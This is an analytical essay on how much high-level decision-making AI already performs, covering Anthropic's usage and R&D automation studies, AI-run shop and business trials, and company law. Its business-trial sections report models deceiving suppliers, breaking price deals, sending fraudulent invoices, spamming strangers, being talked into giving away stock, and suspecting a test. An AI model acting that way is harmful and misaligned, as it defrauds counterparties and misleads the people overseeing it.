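Catalini and colleagues accept this exception. They note that people can safely use a proof or a predicted protein structure without understanding how a machine produced it, as long as they can check the result. Once a check becomes mechanical, such as running a set of tests on a program, they reclassify it as execution. The remaining checking is therefore human by definition, which makes the exception hard to count against their argument. Human checking could still become a small part of the economy, and we cannot tell from the model alone whether it will.

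They are more sceptical of using one AI system to judge another, because systems with similar training may share blind spots. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) makes the related point that a system checking itself cannot detect errors it makes consistently.

Suppose a second AI checks the labels for a few cents each. If it misses 10% of the errors, the share of wrong labels falls from 10% to 1%. If it shares most of the first system's blind spots and misses 60%, the share falls only to 6%. That is still below 7.5%, so even a chain that bore all the harm would no longer need the technologist.

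The danger is not knowing which case applies. If 6% of labels are still wrong, a $30 human check is worth paying for when a wrong label would do more than $500 of harm. A chain that believes only 1% are wrong will pay for a check only when the harm would exceed $3,000, so it will skip checks it needs on products where the harm falls between those amounts. Having people occasionally check a random sample would let the chain estimate the true error rate at a fraction of the cost of checking everything.

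*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* adds that being correct is different from being accountable, and that in high-stakes work somebody must understand the output and accept responsibility for it. Gan likewise assumes that some evaluation will stay human because people cannot fully delegate certification and liability. This is a good reason to keep a human signature but a weaker reason to expect human checks, because an insurer can agree to pay for mistakes in work that nobody has read. The person who signs then has formal authority over the work but may have no real authority.

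### Decisions without a test

Automatic checking works well for many low-level decisions, such as the chain's nightly prices, but planning decisions are harder to check. The chain could try a new pricing policy in ten of its stores and compare them with the other 30, but a three-month trial would miss customers who slowly lose trust and leave after a year. Software tests have a similar weakness, since a program can pass them all and still contain a fault that nobody thought to test for.

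*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) sorts work by how new it is and how well a machine can check the result. Routine bug fixes are familiar and easy to check, so an agent can do them almost alone. A new algorithm that comes with a set of tests takes more human effort, but the agent can use the tests to correct itself. Product strategy and frontier research are new and hard to check, so people have to specify what they want and judge what they get. Even with a perfect automatic check, people would still have to specify what they want, because rejecting wrong answers does not reveal the right one.

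The choice of a goal is even harder to test, because people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what to choose. Suppose the chain's owner has to choose between aiming for higher profits and aiming for cheaper food in poor neighbourhoods. An AI system could estimate what each aim would cost and whether a given plan would achieve it, and a second system could check those estimates. But neither system could show that one aim is correct without a standard for comparing them, and choosing that standard is most of the decision.

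A second AI would not provide a neutral standard either. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, compared Meta's Llama model before and after the training that developers use to instil values such as honesty and safety. Each version was asked to rank the interests of groups affected by a business decision. The training changed which groups the model favoured but did not make it neutral. A chain that lets a commercial AI system approve its goals therefore adopts some of the priorities of the company that trained that system. A machine can still choose a goal, but if it chooses badly, nobody can discover the mistake just by checking the facts.

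## How much of the deciding AI already does

Researchers can count how many of the decisions made in pursuing a goal come from people and how many from AI, though no check can show that the goal is the right one. Most of the detailed counts come from Anthropic, which has records of how its customers and staff work with Claude. In that work, AI already makes most of the execution decisions and a sizeable minority of the planning decisions. It can also design and run whole series of experiments, though people still pick nearly all the problems.

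### Who decides in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript and listed the meaningful decisions in it. It classified each decision as planning (what to do, which approach to take or what would count as done) or execution (such as which files to change, what code to write or which commands to run), and credited it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

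Suppose the grocery chain's manager asks the agent for a program that reports how many meals each store throws away. She specifies that it should cover only chilled meals, report every Monday, and count a meal as waste once it passes its date. The agent decides to take the figures from the stock records instead of the tills, then makes dozens of choices about code that she never sees. If the session contains 10 planning and 40 execution decisions, and she makes the average share of each, she makes 7 planning and 8 execution decisions, or 30% of the total. A model that counted smaller choices might find 190 execution decisions in the same session. Her share of the total would then be 22.5%, although she had not handed over any more decisions to the agent. Separate percentages for planning and execution are therefore more informative than a combined one.

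The 70% figure combines choices about the purpose of a session with choices about how to approach it. Users nearly always supply the purpose, because the tool waits for them to type a request, and this accounts for some of their share of planning. Their share of the choices about approach could be a good deal lower. A transcript also shows who stated a choice, but not whether that person could have judged it differently. Still, users reject Claude's plans at a high rate, which suggests that many of them do exercise real authority over planning.

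In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts, and Claude took around ten actions in response to each. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. In about 2% of sessions, Claude averaged more than 100 actions per prompt.

### What an expert adds

Claude also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more than it corrected them. An accountant who has never programmed can therefore rate as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must enforce.

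A novice's prompt typically set off five actions and about 600 words of output, while an expert's set off 12 actions and 3,200 words. These raw figures greatly overstate the amplification, because experts also bring different tasks. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the user's occupation and a few other factors, each step up the expertise scale added only 9% to the actions and 13% to the output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output.

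A session counted as a verified success if the user seemed to have got what they wanted and the transcript contained at least one piece of hard evidence for it, such as a passed test. Among comparable sessions, novices had a verified success 15% of the time, and users rated intermediate or higher 28% to 33% of the time. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

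This is roughly what the bicycle model predicts, since the agent replaces skill at writing code but the user still has to know what the code should do. But the study has no comparison group working without Claude. Experts would presumably beat novices with any tool, or none, so the figures cannot show that AI has made expertise more valuable. The ratings and the outcomes also come from the same transcripts, so a user may look more expert because her session went smoothly and Claude had fewer reasons to correct her.

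Anthropic checked some of its classifications against automatic logs, which showed changed code in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as writing or changing code. This supports the labels for what happened in a session, but the logs don't record whose idea it was, so the 70% and 20% figures rest mainly on one AI model's classification of conversations with another.

The study also leaves out work with no conversation in it, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. A company might write one instruction and have its software send it to Claude thousands of times. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of businesses' use through its programming interface as automation, meaning that they handed over tasks instead of working through them with Claude. The figure for the Claude.ai website was about half. If people make 70% of planning decisions in half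 of all sessions and 20% in the other half, their overall share is 45%. The 20% is my guess, but the average over all use is very probably below 70%.

### Choosing the next step

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, describes how the company's engineers make broader decisions as they gain experience. A new engineer might be told to fix a broken export button. Later they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide what a team should build next quarter.

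Claude had largely taken over the first kind of work by then and wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026. It was also far better than people at optimising for a fixed goal. In one regular test, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster without breaking it. The best result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times the original speed.

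Deciding where an investigation should go next is harder to score. Anthropic reviewed sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took what turned out to be a detour. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

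Anthropic points out that the comparison is not fair, because it includes only moments when the human choice could have been better. A second researcher of equal ability would probably win more than half of these comparisons. So the 51% is a weak result, and even the 64% does not show that the model has better judgment than the researchers. The judge could also see the outcome of the researcher's step but had to predict the outcome of the model's, which may have favoured the model.

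A footnote describes the opposite test. On 127 moments where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This at least shows that the judge did not simply favour other Claude models. It also lets us work out roughly when a researcher should hand over these decisions. If a share q of all moments are detours in the making, and the rest are strong moves, the model wins

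0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of the time. This passes one half only when q is above 0.68. A researcher would have to be going astray at two moments out of three before following the model every time gave her the better step more often than not. (The 20% covers several models, so the figure for Mythos Preview alone may be different.)

A model like this could still be very useful to someone who asks for a second opinion whenever she feels stuck, but people on a detour often don't feel stuck, so they may not ask.

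The improvement is more informative than either percentage. Both models faced the same moments and the same kind of judge, so the unfairness affects their scores in much the same way. The rise from about 66 wins to about 83 in five months suggests real progress, though 129 moments are too few to measure its size very precisely.

### Whole research projects

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a whole project that AI agents had carried out themselves. The project addressed a question from AI safety research, roughly whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much a method closed the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those are 60% and 80%, a method that reaches 70% closes half of the gap.

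Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of computing and 800 combined hours of work. On the 60-to-80 scale, that would put the researchers at 64.6% and the agents at 79.4%. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment, shared their findings and decided what to try next. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

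If each researcher worked a 40-hour week, the agents had the advantage of ten times as many hours, and they recovered less of the gap per hour than the researchers did. The first gains are usually the easiest, so the researchers might not have caught up even with the same number of hours. At $22.50 an hour for computing, with many agents working in parallel, few laboratories would care about the extra hours.

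A more serious limitation is that the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents were working to raise a score, so this was partly work that a machine can check for itself. They may have found a method that suited the test better than the problem behind it. Humans decided that the score measured something worth knowing, which was a high-level decision by the definition used here.

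*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a later test, *InnovationEval*, with much less impressive results. Agents try to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper that they have never seen. In the first version of the test, the technique to match trains an AI system to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempts by recent leading models achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

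Much of the gap between 97% and 15% comes from the different human baselines. Anthropic's project compared its agents with two researchers who had a week. *InnovationEval* used a published method as its baseline, and most ideas that researchers try are never published. Choosing a published success as the standard favours the humans, just as choosing 129 detours favoured the AI. The test also includes only one paper so far, so the 15% could change a lot when Owen and Bye add others.

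People chose the problem in both cases, so neither result shows whether AI could pick one worth solving. In June, Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's judgment when it had to choose goals.

### An index of automation

These tests measure how well AI does a small piece of research. In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure how much of its own AI research and development Claude was actually doing. The index it used is one of three measurements proposed in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The others cover the oversight of agents and the division of computing power.

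The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but its tasks are too broad to show much about AI laboratories. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI had automated each one:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
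| 1 Marginal | Helps now and then, for example with looking things up | Work as before |
| 2 Assists | Speeds up parts of the task | Mostly drive, and review everything |
| 3 Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Make the calls and join the parts together |
| 4 Leads | Does most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 Autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

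IT之家 reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. One Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part. A separate Claude then assigned the level of AI involvement.

By August, Claude led 26% of the work, and more than 90% stood at level 3 or higher. About two-thirds was therefore collaboration, in which a person still made the calls. None of it was fully autonomous. In February Claude had led less than 1%. (KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, has it at 1% in March, which would make the rise slightly faster still.)

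Part of the jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may come from the way the scale works. Suppose that in February a quarter of all tasks were just short of level 4 because a person had to step in once or twice at the end. A modest improvement in the model would move all of them to level 4 together, and the index would rise sharply although the daily work had changed only a little. The same could happen at level 5, so although no work was fully autonomous in August, a good deal of it may have been close.

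The share of work that AI leads can also rise without anybody giving up a decision, because AI can take on jobs that people had long put off. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors in Anthropic's software, a job that its supervisor thought would have taken a person four years. If AI leads one of a team's 100 tasks, and the team then adds 34 clean-up jobs led by AI, AI's share goes from 1% to 26% while people do exactly what they did before. I doubt that this explains most of the rise, because Anthropic also found that staff corrected Claude or took over from it less and less often. But some of the 26% may be work that people had been putting off.

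The scale measures how independently a machine works, not how high-level its decisions are. The grocery chain's nightly pricing program would score 5 because it needs almost no human involvement, yet it decides nothing important. An AI system that drafted the chain's whole strategy for the owner's approval would score 4. Level 4 also doesn't distinguish between a supervisor with real authority, who studies each result, and one with mostly formal authority, who signs whatever arrives.

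KSL reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. This comes to about one decision per agent every 80 seconds, day and night. If people had to approve every decision, at one every ten seconds through eight-hour working days, Anthropic would need more than 16,000 full-time approvers. Machines already make the lowest-level decisions there, as they have long done in split-second stock trading.

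According to Anthropic, the decisions its staff still made themselves in mid-2026 were mainly about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. The company called these a human advantage "for now".

### An outside look at the same company

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective, and Anthropic replaced human raters with Claude. An AI system that misunderstands how its work goes wrong could make the same mistake when grading that work. Anthropic also has a stake in the results, though it is hard to say whether it would prefer high or low figures, because high ones are good advertising for Claude but also alarm regulators.

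METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI. Most of the gain came from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life".

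Like the index, this shows a lot of collaboration and little full autonomy, but readers have to take much of it on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it adds that much of the removed evidence could be read in more than one way.

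A doubling is also far less than the growth in code might suggest. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Suppose that half of a project's time used to be spent writing code, and the other half deciding what to try and reviewing the results. If only the coding becomes eight times faster, the project takes 1/16 + 1/2 of its former time, or about 56%, so the overall speedup is less than 1.8. The split is hypothetical, and Anthropic thinks that counting lines of code overstates the gain, but the example shows how people who make a small fraction of the decisions can still limit how fast a project moves. Anthropic says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

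### Ordinary firms

Few companies resemble Anthropic, whose staff build the AI systems they use and often get them before anyone else. Banks and insurers make a useful contrast because regulators ask them what they do. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British finance, surveyed firms about AI. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, reports that 75% of the firms that replied were already using it. Of the uses they described, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but the firms called only 2% fully autonomous.

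That is more full autonomy than Anthropic found in its own research two years later, probably because the work is different. Finance had automated narrow, repetitive decisions such as spotting card fraud long before chatbots, and a system that blocks suspicious payments overnight cannot wait for a clerk. Research at an AI company has fewer tasks like that.

The 2% is also a share of uses, and one use can involve an enormous number of decisions. Imagine a bank with 50 uses of AI. One works alone and screens a million payments a day, while each of the other 49 helps staff with 100 decisions a day. Only 2% of the bank's uses are autonomous, but that one system makes more than 99% of the decisions involving AI. The two figures could be used to support opposite claims about whether people or machines run the bank, and neither measures who makes its larger decisions, such as whether to lend to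 a struggling airline.

Sisodia infers from the survey that firms automate pieces of work faster than they hand over final responsibility. Morgan Stanley's early assistants, for example, searched the bank's own research for its advisers and drafted their follow-up emails, and somebody could read the results before they had any effect. Sisodia suggests delegating more only where mistakes are easy to reverse and somebody can check the work independently. Under that rule, credit approval and trading would pass to machines later than note-taking, even if AI were equally good at all three.

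Foundation models, general-purpose systems such as Claude and ChatGPT, made up only 17% of the uses in the survey, and in 2024 few firms had agents that could carry out a long task alone. At Anthropic, the share of work that Claude led rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. Banks move more slowly and must satisfy regulators, but a figure from 2024 is still weak evidence of how much they delegate to AI at the end of 2026.

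## Trials of AI running a whole business or holding an office

Banks delegate parts of their work to AI, but since 2025 a few researchers have put AI agents in charge of entire businesses, including an office snack shop, a boutique and a café. Most of the real businesses lost money. People also kept more control than "AI-run" suggests, because they chose the purpose, supplied the money and could stop the trial.

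### Project Vend

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the staff's messaging system. Claudius was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

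The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. At one point it also promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this.

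Anthropic and Andon Labs held formal authority throughout, and Claudius had real authority over stock and prices. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, real authority goes to whoever has the information, but customers in this shop gained a good deal of it by repeatedly asking for lower prices.

A second phase used newer Claude models and expanded to New York and London. By the end, the business had few loss-making weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025). Claudius could now see what each item had cost, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. It still couldn't pay for anything itself, so every purchase went through a person.

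The researchers also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. A full refund loses as much revenue as four 25% discounts on the same item. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash's management. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses, and on some nights they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. A third agent, which designed and sold custom clothing, was more useful, probably because it had a separate job.

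People had to intervene several times while the agents were running the business. Claudius and Cash were about to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance when an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such deals. Another employee persuaded Claudius that a colleague called Mihir had won an election for chief executive, and the researchers had to take back control. Wall Street Journal reporters later manipulated a version of the shopkeeper into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

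### Simulated businesses

A simulation lets researchers run the same business many times with different models. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced the best-known one in *Vending-Bench* (2025) to test whether AI agents stay on task over long periods. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a model runs one vending machine for a simulated year. The model looks for suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles refunds. Some suppliers cheat, and others go out of business.

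GPT-6 Astra led the table in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* in September 2026, with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000, four times as much. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month, and at that pace models would need almost five more years to catch up. That projection relies on the estimated human figure and assumes steady progress, which may not continue.

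Models in Vending-Bench are told that only the final bank balance counts. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use in negotiations, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. In an earlier competition between models, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). People chose a goal that rewarded dishonesty, but nobody told the models to lie. The amplifier view is hard to apply to such cases, because the creators' choice of goal explains the pressure to deceive but not the particular fraud.

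Some models also suspect that the business isn't real. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on Vending-Bench 2. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the model remembered details from the paper about the test. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its low score may therefore understate how well it would run a real vending machine.

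*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on managing 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. It also ran a conventional program on the same task, a comparison that most such tests lack. The program set stock targets from the past 30 days' sales, refilled the machines weekly and tried small price changes.

| | Final assets, thousand yuan |
|---|---|
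| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 |
| Conventional program | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 |

Every model made money in all three of its runs, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for weeks, with 2,158 already in the warehouse. DeepSeek's model paid 35 yuan for a visit to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the day before. GPT-6.1 Sol set the worst prices of the five, but it seems to have won by choosing better products than the other models and keeping the shelves fuller than the program did. Several of the models were cheaper ones, so the table is weak evidence of what the best AI available can do. It suggests that running known machines is close to what Simon called a programmed decision, since rules based on inventory theory from the 1950s did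 it fairly well.

### Real shops and new companies

Luna, an AI built on Claude, manages Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026. The owners gave it $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. In *On Running a Real Business*, which Luna wrote 13 days after the opening, it listed deals with local artists and a new book club among its achievements. It made most daily decisions alone and turned to "the Board" when stuck. By September, a Slashdot headline described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast.

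In August, Luna became the first AI manager at the company to have a worker dismissed. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written a lateness policy but forgotten it, and somebody had to remind it. After several warnings, Luna recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Andon Labs held the formal authority because it is the staff's legal employer, which Fortune (2026) describes as one of their protections. It is harder to tell how much real authority Luna had, because most human managers would also have dismissed someone who was late for three-quarters of their shifts. A better test would be a dismissal that Andon Labs thought was wrong.

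Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, a Google Gemini agent. Mona's instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. In about a month, the café took in $5,700 and used up more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setting up. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that in November the café was still unprofitable and made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

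A human owner might also have struggled with the café. Without similar human-run shops nearby for comparison, nobody can say how much of the loss the AI caused. The gloves and the tomatoes are clearer evidence, because they would have been mistakes at any location.

In all the trials above, people chose the kind of business, but Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* left that choice to the AI. Three leading models each started five real companies, with names such as Same Day Funeral Programs and Translated by Tomorrow. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company had a bank account, a debit card and a website. Andon Labs banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours and a product that customers could not get just by asking a chatbot.

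| | Sales | Average loss per company |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending very little. All three models lost money, and one that spent nothing would have beaten them. Most new companies lose money in their first three days, so these losses don't show that the ideas were bad. Claude's 11 sales to strangers may be a better sign of a good idea than Astra's smaller loss.

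An experiment with fewer rules went much worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models each got an unlocked computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. After email providers blocked its mass mailings, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them spam. Several agents were idle most of the time, one for more than 40 hours straight. The experimenters cancelled the invoices and closed the accounts.

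The table sets out what people had settled in advance in six of these trials, and what they left open.

| | Purpose | Starting money | Kind of business | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | People: profit | People | People, but the AI could widen the range | People |
| Vending-Bench 2 | People: bank balance | People: $500 | People | After a year, or over 10 days of unpaid fees |
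| Andon Market | People: profit | People: $100,000 | People: a shop, with goods the AI chose | People |
| Stockholm café | People: profit and a friendly café | People: $21,000 | People | People |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | People: profit | People: $1,000 per company | AI | After 77 hours |
| Bottleneck Labs | People: as much money as possible | People: $300 per model | AI | After 72 hours |

AI chose the line of business, a high-level decision, in two of the six trials, but it did not choose the purpose in any of them. An agent that decided another café was unnecessary could not have returned Andon Labs' money and gone into something else.

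### Executives, observers and a minister

Some companies have given an AI system a senior title instead of a business to run. In 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon Websoft appointed an AI system called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. The company said Tang Yu analysed data and supported decisions in daily operations. Many firms use ordinary software for this work. The rum maker Dictador gave a similar title to Mika, a humanoid robot, but people still made major decisions such as whom to hire and fire. Human directors held formal authority in both companies, and the titles are poor evidence that either machine had much real authority.

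*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) mentions International Holding Company, a firm in the United Arab Emirates that has used AI to observe its board. An observer has no vote and so no formal authority. But if it has analysed a thousand pages that the directors have not read, and they usually follow its suggestions, it may have more real authority than some of them.

In the most prominent case, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister responsible for public procurement in September 2025 and promised that it would make government contracts free of corruption. Diella had previously helped citizens use the state's online services. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so the formal authority stayed with him rather than the software.

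Diella's real authority over contracts depends on how officials use it. If it scores the bids and officials always accept the highest score, much of the control passes to the system and to the people who write its criteria and supply its data. Those people could still take bribes, even though the system cannot. Bidders would also have far stronger reasons to manipulate Diella than Anthropic's staff had to persuade Claudius to give away a tungsten cube.

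### What company law allows

Company law generally prevents an AI system from holding a director's formal authority. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be human. In the United Kingdom, a company needs at least one human director, and in Germany every member of a public company's management board must be human. Directors may take advice from AI and let it run daily operations, as long as they continue to supervise the company. These laws can ensure that a person signs off on a decision, but it is harder to ensure that the person could have decided otherwise.

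A limited liability company (LLC) may offer a way round this, because its owners, called members, can arrange its management largely by contract. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, explored the idea in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and later work. The owner of the grocery chain, for example, could form an LLC with herself as its only member and sign an agreement that the company will do whatever a certain AI system decides. She would then transfer the stores to the company and resign. Many American statutes dissolve an LLC after a set time without members, often 90 days, but Bayern argued that some let the agreement override this rule. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept such a company. If courts did accept one, nobody inside it would hold even formal authority, though courts and tax officials would still have power over it.

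Fagan argues that owners give managers discretion because written instructions are incomplete. A manager ordered to buy raw materials at a fixed price, for example, would miss a saving when the market fell. But when an owner can compute the best decision, or have a machine do so continuously, a manager's discretion is worth less. Owners could then split off routine operations into separate companies that follow detailed written instructions. The remaining manager would resemble a trustee, who protects property, more than a director, who makes business judgments.

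Fagan concedes that no corporation has eliminated managerial discretion, because some changes are impossible to foresee. The trials fit both parts of Fagan's argument. The conventional program succeeded with vending machines, which suggests that much of that work is computable and hardly needs a manager. The 15 new companies had to find something that strangers want to buy, which seems much less computable.

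Fagan mainly asks who would own a business that runs itself. An automated newsletter could collect articles, email them to subscribers and take payments indefinitely, even if every record of its owner were lost. Such a business might also escape tax and undercut competitors that pay it. If someone can trace the software to its creator, Fagan would usually make the creator its owner. If nobody can, and it runs on a large provider's servers, ownership would go to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody, with a bounty if the business isn't worth claiming without one. That rule would give the right to decide to someone who already has some actual control, although even with access to the program, the new owner may have little idea why it does what it does.

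## What people do when high-level decisions are delegated

An owner who lets an AI system choose the line of business, as happened in two of those trials, has less left to decide. People could still do work that others prefer a person to do, own the machines, live on what the machines earn, tell the machines what they want, or take responsibility for what goes wrong. They could also check the machines' work, as long as machines can't do that themselves. Each role lasts only while something it depends on stays scarce, and some would pay very little.

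### Pay when machines can do all necessary work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with computers. He assumes that replicating any person's work takes a finite amount of computing power and that the total supply of computing power grows without limit. For physical work, computing power also stands for the energy machines use.

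In this model, bottleneck work is work the economy needs more and more of to keep growing, such as producing energy or delivering goods. Supplementary work is work whose supply can stay the same while everything else grows, without its price becoming unaffordable. Restrepo suggests that crafts, hospitality and judging court cases may be supplementary, and he lists decision making among the likely bottlenecks.

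Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. Simon expected comparative advantage to leave some jobs to people, but it doesn't reserve any bottleneck work for them. Suppose machines did all the pricing and people handled all the complaints. Pricing would expand with compute, but people could handle only a fixed number of complaints. If growth needs more of both, it is worth using some compute for complaints too. People can keep working alongside the machines, but they no longer limit growth.

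From then on, a worker is worth the compute that she saves:

wage = A × C

Here A is the output that one more unit of compute would add, and C is the compute needed to do a worker's job. If she can do several jobs, C is the amount for the job that would take the most compute. An employer won't pay her more than A × C, because a machine could do the job for the same money. If one employer offers less, another can gain by hiring her and using the compute elsewhere.

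In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, each unit of compute adds $1,000 of output a year and replicating any worker takes 50 units, so each worker earns $50,000 a year.

| Units of compute | Total output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 45,000 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% |
| 495,000 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% |

Nobody takes a pay cut, but all the new income goes to whoever owns the compute.

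The real economy is far from the bottom row. Restrepo puts the capacity of all existing computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By those figures, today's computers could replicate 1,000 to 100,000 people, and matching 8 billion would take another 16 to 23 doublings of computing capacity. Brains are only a rough guide to C, though, because a machine may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job.

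### Who could still lose

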